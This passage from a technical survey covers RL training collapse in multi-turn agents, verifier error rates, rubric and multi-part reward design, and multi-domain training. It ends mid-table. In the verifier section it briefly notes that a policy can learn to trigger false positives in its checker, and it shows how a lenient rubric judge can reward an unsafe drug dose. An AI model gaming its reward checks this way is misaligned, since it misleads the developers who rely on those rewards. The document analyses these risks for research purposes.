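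Improbable tokens also produce large gradients. With respect to the logits, the size of a token's gradient is proportional to

ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2p + Σ p_j²),

where p is the probability of the sampled token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the square root is 0.14 when the model samples the common one and 1.27 when it samples the rare one. In a failed rollout, clipping also sets no upper limit on the ratio ρ. If a token's probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.001 since sampling, its gradient is ten times as large.

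SimpleTIR looks for void turns, which contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical cases are unfinished code, repeated text and outputs that stop too early. If a rollout has a void turn, the trainer excludes the whole rollout from the update. Because the other methods were unstable, the table gives their best scores within 1,000 updates.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
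| Plain multi-turn training | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Leaving out the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Leaving out the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stopping at a void turn but training on the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| SimpleTIR | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Filters for improbable tokens and high ratios, the supposed cause of collapse, helped much less than the filter for void turns, which are a symptom, so large gradients are probably only part of the explanation. Rollouts with void turns almost always fail, so dropping them also stops training from penalising the sound turns earlier in the rollout. Xue and colleagues trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models only on mathematics, and they caution that void turns may not be a useful signal in other tasks.

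### Correct answers that become less likely

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Search-R1, a training recipe for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. All four Qwen models tested, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps of GRPO training. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the likelihood of correct rollouts barely changed at first, although the reward was rising. The likelihood then declined slowly from step 60 to step 120, before plunging as the gradients exploded. GRPO is supposed to make correct rollouts more likely. The researchers call this failure to do so lazy likelihood displacement.

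To test individual updates, they sampled eight rollouts for each question, restored the same starting weights, made one GRPO update and measured how the likelihood of the correct rollouts changed. Between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered that likelihood for more than half of the questions.

Multi-turn training collapses because correct and incorrect rollouts increasingly begin alike. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of incorrect rollouts retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct one. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, so that their advantages are +1.73 and the others' are −0.58. If one correct rollout and four incorrect ones share a search query, the advantages applied to that query sum to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 ≈ −0.58, and training makes the query less likely. Similar queries also affect one another through the model's shared weights. As likelihoods fall,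 the gradients from improbable tokens grow, which lowers the likelihoods further.

The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update lowers the likelihood of a turn in a rollout whose advantage is zero or positive. It penalises only the tokens that became less likely. With a penalty weight of 0.01, training collapsed at step 220 instead of about step 200. With a weight of 0.2, it was still stable at step 500. Compared with GRPO's best checkpoints before collapse, LLDS raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 33.6% to 44.1% for the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

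This success doesn't settle the cause, because the penalty also limits how fast the policy can change. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) attributes collapse to a sharp fall in importance ratios. Its method, which also penalises movement away from the previous policy, scored 10.6 points higher than Search-R1. A token's ratio falls exactly when its probability falls, so the two papers may be describing the same event. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead attributes collapse to an imbalance between positive and negative advantages. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) argues that such accounts focus on the optimiser and neglect the search system, the reward design and the training data.

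### A deadlock on malformed outputs

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer HotpotQA questions by choosing documents from a fixed pool, in at most three turns. The reward was the answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer. A rollout received −2 instead if it had broken tags, gave no answer or read no document. The GRPO run improved for 50 steps and then stopped following the required format entirely.

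| Step | GRPO, F1 | GRPO, malformed | CIGPO, F1 | CIGPO, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

At step 200 of the GRPO run, every rollout scored −2, so rewards didn't differ within any group and the policy-gradient loss was exactly zero. Dou calls this a deadlock because the reward could no longer help the policy recover. *What Broke &amp; Why* warns that a loss near zero doesn't mean training has converged.

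The deadlock explains why the run never recovered, but not why it failed. In a group with one valid and one malformed rollout, the valid one always scores higher, so the reward favoured the correct format until the end. Something else must have raised the malformed share from 21% to 90%. The entropy bonus is a plausible cause, because it still acts on silent groups and favours more random text, and the final outputs were random tokens in several scripts. Dou didn't test this. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026) suggests another possible cause, that training over-amplifies the control tokens that structure a tool call, and recommends alternating RL with supervised training.

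The groups contained only two rollouts, which made a deadlock much more likely. If 90.5% of rollouts are malformed, every rollout is malformed in 82% of groups of two, compared with 45% of groups of eight.

Dou's method, Contextual Information-Gain Policy Optimization (CIGPO), adds a reward for each document the agent reads:

r_t = log p_ref(answer | evidence up to turn t) − log p_ref(answer | evidence up to turn t − 1),

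where p_ref is the frozen reference model's probability for the correct answer. If a document raises this probability from 1% to 20%, the turn earns log 20, or about 3.0. The trainer normalises these rewards separately from the F1 scores. Two malformed rollouts that read different documents can now receive different advantages, so the group isn't silent. The signal can prevent a deadlock but probably couldn't end one, because the fully collapsed GRPO policy no longer read any documents.

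By step 200, CIGPO's exact-match rate had fallen to 15.0%, from 24.2% at step 100, and malformed outputs had become more common again, although its F1 score was still rising. Dou ran each method once, on one dataset, and didn't test the new reward separately from its normalisation and schedule. Both methods were unstable in preliminary runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Turn-level rewards can also cause a collapse. *C3* (2026) reports that a PPO agent with such rewards fell from 69.0% to 11.2% success on WebShop as its final reasoning grew repetitive and hit the length limit. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), GRPO agents that earned frequent rewards for accurate predictions collapsed when they learned to be predictable faster than they learned the task. An otherwise identical run that did not divide advantages by the standard deviation avoided this collapse. *What Broke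 &amp; Why* reports a possible loss of 14 percentage points from badly calibrated turn rewards.

### Three coupled causes

*RTPO* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) traces instability to three problems that all come from treating a long interaction as one sequence of tokens.

The first is a difference in context. The sampling software often shortens or summarises earlier turns, but the trainer computes probabilities from the full history. A token with probability 0.5 given the shortened context and 0.4 given the full history has an importance ratio of 0.8 before any update. This mismatch would remain even if both programs used identical arithmetic.

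The second is weak credit for single turns. Let V be the expected reward before a turn, Q the expected reward after the model's action, and μ the average over all rollouts. For a rollout with reward R,

R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ).

The group-relative advantage R − μ is the sum of R − Q, Q − V and V − μ, where R is the trajectory's return, Q is the expected return after the action, V is the expected return before it, and μ is the group's mean return. Only Q − V measures the action's effect. If R = 1, Q = 0.7, V = 0.8 and μ = 0.5, the three terms are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, so an action that lowers the expected return still gets an advantage of +0.5. Li and colleagues treat V − μ as a bias, but it doesn't depend on the action, so it mainly adds noise.

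The third is policy drift. In asynchronous training, short rollouts finish first, and the trainer uses them to update the policy while long ones are still running. Long rollouts therefore lag further behind the current policy, and clipping each token separately doesn't correct the probability of the whole rollout.

Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization (RTPO) starts from a finished rollout and works backwards. At the last turn, it restores the environment, samples several alternatives from the same state, compares their final rewards and updates the policy. It then repeats this one turn earlier, using the updated policy to complete each attempt. The trainer uses exactly the context the model had during sampling. For five turns with seven alternatives each, the method needs 35 extra continuations and an environment that the trainer can restore. The convergence proof assumes that later turns stay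 fixed while earlier ones train, which isn't strictly true of a language model that uses the same weights for every turn.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, RTPO averaged 61.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for GRPO and 57.7% for SeeUPO, an earlier turn-level method. RTPO's average is eight percentage points, or about 15%, higher than GRPO's. The paper's headline improvement of 21.5% over GRPO is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

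Li and colleagues also tested each cause separately. For context, the ratio of training to sampling probabilities stayed at 1.0 with RTPO, while GRPO's began at 0.89 on mathematics and rose to 0.97. For credit, they gave every method the full history during sampling:

| Method and context | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeUPO, shortened | 20.0% | 23.3% | 67.5% | 84.2% |
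| RTPO, shortened | 33.3% | 26.7% | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| SeeUPO, full | 73.3% | 53.3% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| RTPO, full | 66.7% | 70.0% | 93.3% | 86.6% |

Keeping the full history mattered far more than the choice of method. With full histories, RTPO led ARPO, the closest competitor, by only one point on average. RTPO's contexts already matched when histories were shortened, so most of its gain from the full history must come from the additional information rather than from removing a mismatch.

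For drift, sampling new continuations instead of reusing old ones raised the success rate on GAIA, a benchmark for research assistants, from 23.3% to 29.1%, or six more questions out of 103. It made no real difference on HLE, a set of difficult exam questions. These tests compare accuracy and token probabilities, so they are better evidence about performance than about whether RTPO prevents a collapse.

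### Warning signs

Several measurements changed before the reward fell, but most of the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks.

| Source | Sign | Timing | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGEN* | Narrower spread of rewards | About 50 steps before collapse on Frozen Lake, no lead on Sokoban | 0.5 billion parameters, games |
| *RAGEN-2* | Reasoning less specific to the prompt | Before success fell | Mainly 3 billion parameters, games and mathematics |
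| Deng and colleagues | Correct rollouts less likely | About 60 steps before the plunge | 3 billion parameters, Wikipedia search |
| *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* | Lower entropy, near-perfect predictions and near-maximum length together | 73, 53 and 13 steps before three collapses | Prediction rewards, models including 1.7 and 8 billion parameters |

A narrow spread of rewards can also mean that the agent nearly always succeeds. On Frozen Lake, the spread narrowed while performance was near its best. The direction of entropy is no more reliable as a warning sign, because entropy rose sharply before the collapses in Search-R1 and fell in other collapses. Gradient spikes come late, and the *RAGEN* agents rarely recovered after them.

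Larger models can also collapse. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter coding agent whose training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in 29 steps, while its validation reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014. In almost every group, all attempts failed, so the rewards provided no learning signal. The KL term grew to 150 times its initial size. Agreement between sampler and trainer dropped below 0.95 only eight steps before the developers stopped the run, too late to serve as an early warning. The paper treats an average turn count close to one as a sign that a run can't be recovered.

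*Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents on interactions of more than 75 turns, intervenes in training only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. It then resumes from the last checkpoint before the collapse, this time encouraging exploration. The paper argues that encouraging exploration from the start would interfere with learning while the agent is still exploring well by itself.

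## Building reward signals for specialised domains

Even when training is stable, the model learns only what the reward measures. In a specialised domain, the reward must turn a professional standard, such as working software or sound medical advice, into a number that a program or judge model can compute for every rollout.

### What each domain can check

| Domain | What the reward can check | What the check misses |
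|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The final answer, against a known solution | Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer |
| Software | Whether the program runs and passes its tests | Errors that no test covers |
| Search | Whether the answer matches a reference and the retrieved documents support it | Good answers and evidence that the reference omits |
| Medicine | Criteria from doctors or from a reference answer | Risks that the criteria leave out |
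| Law | Whether a cited case exists and the quotation is accurate | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Finance | Figures and calculations | Whether the assumptions and the advice are sensible |

Even formal checks have gaps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the longer tests made mistakes too. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

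In medicine, law and finance, it takes expert judgement to assess the most important qualities of an answer. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) turn that judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model uses to score each answer. Rubrics can also supplement a checkable reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning behind a right answer. It also describes a study in which combining rubrics with checkable rewards worked better than using either alone.

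### A software reward in seven parts

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write Python programs for 2,641 problems from the practice site LeetCode. Their reward adds seven parts:

| Check | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Required output format | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 |
| Runs without errors | 0.25 |
| Passes every test | 0.60 |
| Structure resembles the reference solution | 0.30 × similarity, from 0 to 1 |
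| Runs faster than the reference solution | 0.20 × share of time saved, only if every test passes |

A correctly formatted program that passes every test earns at least 1.00. A program that fails any test earns at most 0.70, even if it has the same structure as the reference solution, so correct programs rank first. The partial rewards give the policy a training signal on problems it never solves.

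Plain GRPO used this reward poorly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The first two columns of scores come from 228 held-out LeetCode problems, and the last column gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Method | Runs without errors | Passes every test | Four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 80.7% | 14.9% | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 85.5% | 15.8% | 47.3% |
| CorrGRPO | 80.7% | 24.1% | 51.5% |

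After GRPO, 11 more of the 228 programs ran without errors, but only two more passed every test. A likely reason is that dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward. In a group of two programs that both run but fail the tests, similarity scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give rewards of 0.58 and 0.52, and advantages of +1 and −1. If both programs run but only one passes the tests, the advantages are also +1 and −1.

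CorrGRPO subtracts the same mean but divides by

√( Σ_l Σ_m ρ_lm ),

where ρ_lm is the correlation between reward parts l and m within the group. Correlations don't depend on the size of the rewards. In both example groups only one part varies, so the divisor is 1. The advantages are ±0.03 for the difference in similarity and ±0.30 for the difference in correctness.

With three smaller models, plain GRPO did raise the four-benchmark average, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. CorrGRPO added another 0.8 to 2.3.

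### Right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

Even a carefully designed check can reject a right answer. In *PanoEnv*, Lin and Zheng (2026) trained a vision-language model on questions about 360-degree images, with a separate check for each of five answer types. An estimated distance earns the full accuracy reward if it is within 10% of the truth and half if it is within 20%, whatever unit the model uses. But the check for yes-or-no questions requires an exact match, so it rejects "Yes, it is" when the expected answer is "Yes". The 7-billion-parameter model still reached 52.9% accuracy, compared with 49.3% for the best of 14 existing models.

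A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. In a group of eight answers, two of them right, a single verifier error changes the advantages as follows.

| Verifier | Accepted right answers | Rejected right answer | Accepted wrong answer | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.73 | – | – | −0.58 |
| One false negative | +2.65 | −0.38 | – | −0.38 |
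| One false positive | +1.29 | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Training makes a correct answer less likely if it is marked wrong (a false negative), and reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones if it is marked correct (a false positive). If all eight answers in a group were wrong and one was marked correct, that answer would receive an advantage of +2.65. Without the false positive, all eight rewards would be equal and the group would provide no training signal, so the group's entire signal would come from the grading error.

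Over many groups, random errors partly cancel. Let f₊ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and f₋ the share of right answers that it rejects. The average reward is then f₊ for a wrong answer and 1 − f₋ for a right one. Subtracting the group mean leaves only the difference between them,

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋,

which scales the mean-centred training signal. At J = 1 the verifier is perfect, at J = 0 its reward contains no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. Gupta and Joshi collect these error rates:

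| Verifier and test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge applying medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge applying science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

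The last two rows show disagreement with a panel of stronger models, not human experts. The rows aren't a ranking because the tests differ. Still, rule-based checkers usually err by rejecting right answers, while prompted language models usually err by accepting wrong ones. On general science questions, the rule-based checkers in one study recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers.

False positives and false negatives reduce J equally but affect hard prompts differently. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time. At the language model's error rates on MATH-500, the verifier accepts correct answers amounting to 4.2% of the total and wrong answers amounting to 31.9%, so almost nine in ten rewarded answers are wrong. At the rule-based checker's rates, no rewarded answers are wrong. In a code-generation experiment, models scored 20.8 when the verifier made no errors. With J fixed at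 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Training can tolerate many random errors. In another experiment in the review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions left J at only 0.2, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, so J alone doesn't predict the outcome.

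Real errors also follow patterns. When the same correct answers were rewritten in equivalent forms, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most rejections of right answers to ordinary words in the answer or the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that rule-based checkers reject right answers more often as policies get stronger. A policy can learn to write its answers in the form the checker expects, which is mostly harmless, but false positives that it can learn to trigger are far more dangerous.

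TinyV corrects false negatives by using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made training steps 6% longer, though TinyV's own false-positive rate is unknown. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker, but it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

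### How a medical rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question.

A stronger language model first writes a rubric for each question. It works from a reference answer, which stands in for an expert, and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, where a pitfall is a likely mistake to avoid. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria:

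| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the severity of the acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
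| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A judge model, GPT-4o mini in these experiments, then reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. With c_j = 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w_j for its weight, the reward is

r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j.

In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1.

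The weighted sum can give substantial credit to bad advice. The weights in the example add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer calculates 780 mEq correctly from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. It meets the first and fifth criteria and scores 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. If a lenient judge also credits the calculation, although the answer never mentions a reduced dose, the reward rises to 0.45. An answer that recommends 150 mEq, explains the partial correction and warns of the risk, but omits the calculation, scores 0.49, only 0.04 more than the leniently judged answer that recommends about five times the dose.

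Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with simpler rewards. They trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric scores below come from the version with a single overall score.

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
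| Judge's score guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The reference answer and the rubric each helped, and they performed about equally well when used alone. Rubrics written by doctors led to a score of 34.8%, close to the best result from automatically generated ones. The labels added little; in a separate test, removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours a policy trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, the same model judged the training answers and the HealthBench answers. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was a more independent test. The relative gain over training on the plain judge's score was at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

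Gunjal and colleagues measured judges' agreement with experts by altering answers that medical practitioners had approved and counting how often a judge scored the approved version higher. Rubrics increased agreement for judges of every size, most of all for small ones, and rubrics based on reference answers worked better than rubrics written without them. This test is probably easier than ranking two answers that doctors might disagree about. In another study, 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85% on disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%.

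### When one total hides several rewards

Adding rewards discards information. If one reward is for correctness and another for brevity, a long right answer scores (1, 0) and a short wrong one scores (0, 1). Both total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that the same happens for any rewards with equal weighted totals. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that adding rewards also favours whichever reward varies most.

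Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately and then add the results. For two rewards, their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), computes

A = w₁ · (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + w₂ · (r₂ − μ₂)/σ₂,

and then standardises these values across the batch. With equal weights, a group of four answers gets the following advantages:

| Scores for correctness and brevity | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
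|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| (0, 1) | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| (0, 1) | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| (0, 0) | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO ranks the right answer first only because right answers are rarer than short ones in this group. With two right answers and one short one, the short wrong answer would rank first. If every answer earns exactly one of the two rewards, the normalised scores are opposites and still sum to zero. This happens in one of the GDPO paper's examples, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), although the paper expects nonzero advantages.

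The experiments are more favourable to GDPO. In a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format in 80.7% of its outputs with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy and never learned the format.

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded a small DeepSeek-R1 model for answering correctly and for keeping answers to at most 4,000 tokens. The model scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO and 29.4% after training with GDPO. GDPO therefore kept accuracy about the same, while the share of answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5%.

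Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, though more answers exceeded the length limit. If the rewards are written as (correctness, length), this condition turns (0, 1) into (0, 0). The remaining outcomes, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have different totals, so even plain GRPO can rank them correctly. Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference, because the model still learned the easier objective first.

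Other developers have adopted GDPO, for molecule design in *C-MORAL* (2026) and for a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). In the independent CorrGRPO coding experiments, however, GDPO's average was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three of the four model sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest. CorrGRPO beat both at every size, although, like GRPO, it sums the rewards and so can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). The size of the updates seems to have mattered more in those experiments than distinguishing between such reward combinations.

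Verma tried a similar separate normalisation in four runs of the search agent, and none beat the ordinary summed reward. Verma attributes this to answer quality, supporting evidence and search cost rising and falling together, so that their separate advantages partly cancel. The summed reward also already made credit for good behaviour depend on a correct answer. One run crashed and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against separate normalisation in general.

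*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences can interfere with one another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that GDPO keeps favouring rewards that the policy has nearly maximised. They multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is that reward's batch average as a fraction of its range and γ sets the strength of the reduction. With γ = 1, a format reward averaging 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward averaging 0.40 keeps 60%. This gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per setting.

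GDPO has an advantage over GRPO when one reward should stay small. If every answer in a group fails the task, an added reward is the only part of the total that varies, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarges it to full size whatever its weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* varied the weight of such a reward over a tenfold range and found no trend in the size of the normalised signal, and training collapsed at every weight. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation and then multiplies by the weight, so a small weight still has an effect.

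### Overconfidence about uncertain outcomes

A check can be perfectly accurate even when the outcome is partly random. A biology experiment, for example, may give different results when repeated. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict the probability of such outcomes. If a model predicts p̂, its reward is log p̂ when the event happens and log(1 − p̂) when it does not. The average reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability.

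GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes which strategy is best. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The trainer scores both against the same observed outcome.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, GRPO | Advantage of 0.9, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +1 | +0.13 |
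| Event does not happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −1 | −0.55 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | +0.40 | −0.08 |

Predicting 0.7 earns a higher average reward than predicting 0.9, but GRPO reinforces 0.9. The overconfident prediction of 0.9 earns slightly more than 0.7 when the event happens and much less when it doesn't. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the more frequent outcome determines the sign of the average advantage. Without the division, the average advantage has the correct sign.

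In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value available, 1% or 99%. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on data from real CRISPR experiments to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 with a version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by it either, reached about 0.04.

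Accuracy hardly differed, at 67% with GRPO and 68% without the division, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss the overconfidence. The case against the division is therefore stronger for random outcomes than for mathematics, where the reference answer is fixed. The tool-calling result shows that dropping the division isn't always safe when there are several rewards.

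### Training without an answer key

When a problem has no reference answer, test or expert criteria, the reward can be based on the model's own outputs, for example on whether an answer matches the majority or how confident the model is. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three confidence rewards on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 300 steps. With all three, accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed. The collapse came latest with self-certainty, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. The rewards had almost no correlation with accuracy during training, so a developer without an answer key could not have used them to detect the collapse.

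PRISM adds a process reward model, a second model that judges the steps of a solution. It gives each paragraph a probability of being correct and the whole solution another. If m is the lowest paragraph score and c the score for the whole, the reward is their harmonic mean,

r = 2mc / (m + c).

With c = 0.9 and one doubtful paragraph at 0.1, the reward is only 0.18. Used alone, this reward kept rising while measured accuracy fell, because the policy stopped putting its final answer in the required box. Self-certainty taught the format better. PRISM therefore combines the two:

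A = γ · A_certainty + A_process.

It normalises each advantage separately, as GDPO does, and γ sets the weight of self-certainty. The scores below are from the end of training.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters, GSM8K | MATH-500 | 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 68.6% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Known answers | 84.6% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| Self-certainty only | 1.1% | 12.4% | 46.6% | 69.8% |
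| Process model only | 74.6% | 62.0% | 51.4% | 58.0% |
| PRISM | 82.3% | 63.6% | 84.3% | 73.2% |

PRISM nearly matched training with known answers on the smaller model and outperformed it on the larger one. The paper's headline gain of about 34 points over self-certainty is largely due to the smaller model collapsing under self-certainty training. Across three benchmarks, the average difference was 54 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. The larger model started with a lower GSM8K score than the smaller one, so some of its improvement probably came from learning the answer format.

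Gains on MATH-500 should also be interpreted with caution. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised the score of a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. Random rewards gave much smaller gains on AIME 2025 and with other model families.

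PRISM moves the need for verification to the process reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, more than the smaller policy it was training. If this model misses a type of error, the policy can learn to make it. Ghimire and colleagues tested PRISM only on mathematics and code, and they warn that outside those tests it could produce persuasive but wrong answers and amplify biases. The process reward model also slows training.

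Majority voting can deteriorate similarly. At the start of one run in the review, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly received no reward. In a longer run reported elsewhere, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Some outside checking can prevent this. In one study, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

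## Training domain specialists and combining them

Each reward, such as one for software repair or medical advice, trains one ability, but developers want a single model that has all of them. They can train on every domain in one run, or train a specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists. In 2026, several developers of large open-weight models moved to the second approach.

### What happens in a mixed run

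GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which evens out differences in reward scale between domains. Without this step, a domain that scores answers 0 or 10 gets ten times the weight of one that scores them 0 or 1. Longer answers also get more weight if every token in a batch counts equally, so a 50,000-token software repair weighs as much as a hundred 500-token answers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, adds that each new domain leaves fewer samples per batch for the others, which weakens the signal for all of them.

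Domains can influence training unequally even when they are sampled equally and advantages are normalised. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on four equally sampled tasks. The squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH problems, although programming was among the tasks that improved least. In a run on three mathematics datasets, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times larger than those of the other datasets, long after the model had stopped improving at it. Differences in reward, advantage or answer length did not explain the gaps.

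*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) examined whether domains help or harm one another. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained five copies with GRPO, each on one domain. The benchmarks test mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA-Diamond), following detailed instructions (IFBench) and tool use (BFCL).

| RL training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond | IFBench | BFCL v3 |
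|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 38.4% | 50.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.7% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 40.1% | 50.3% |
| Programming | 61.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 39.5% | 50.6% |
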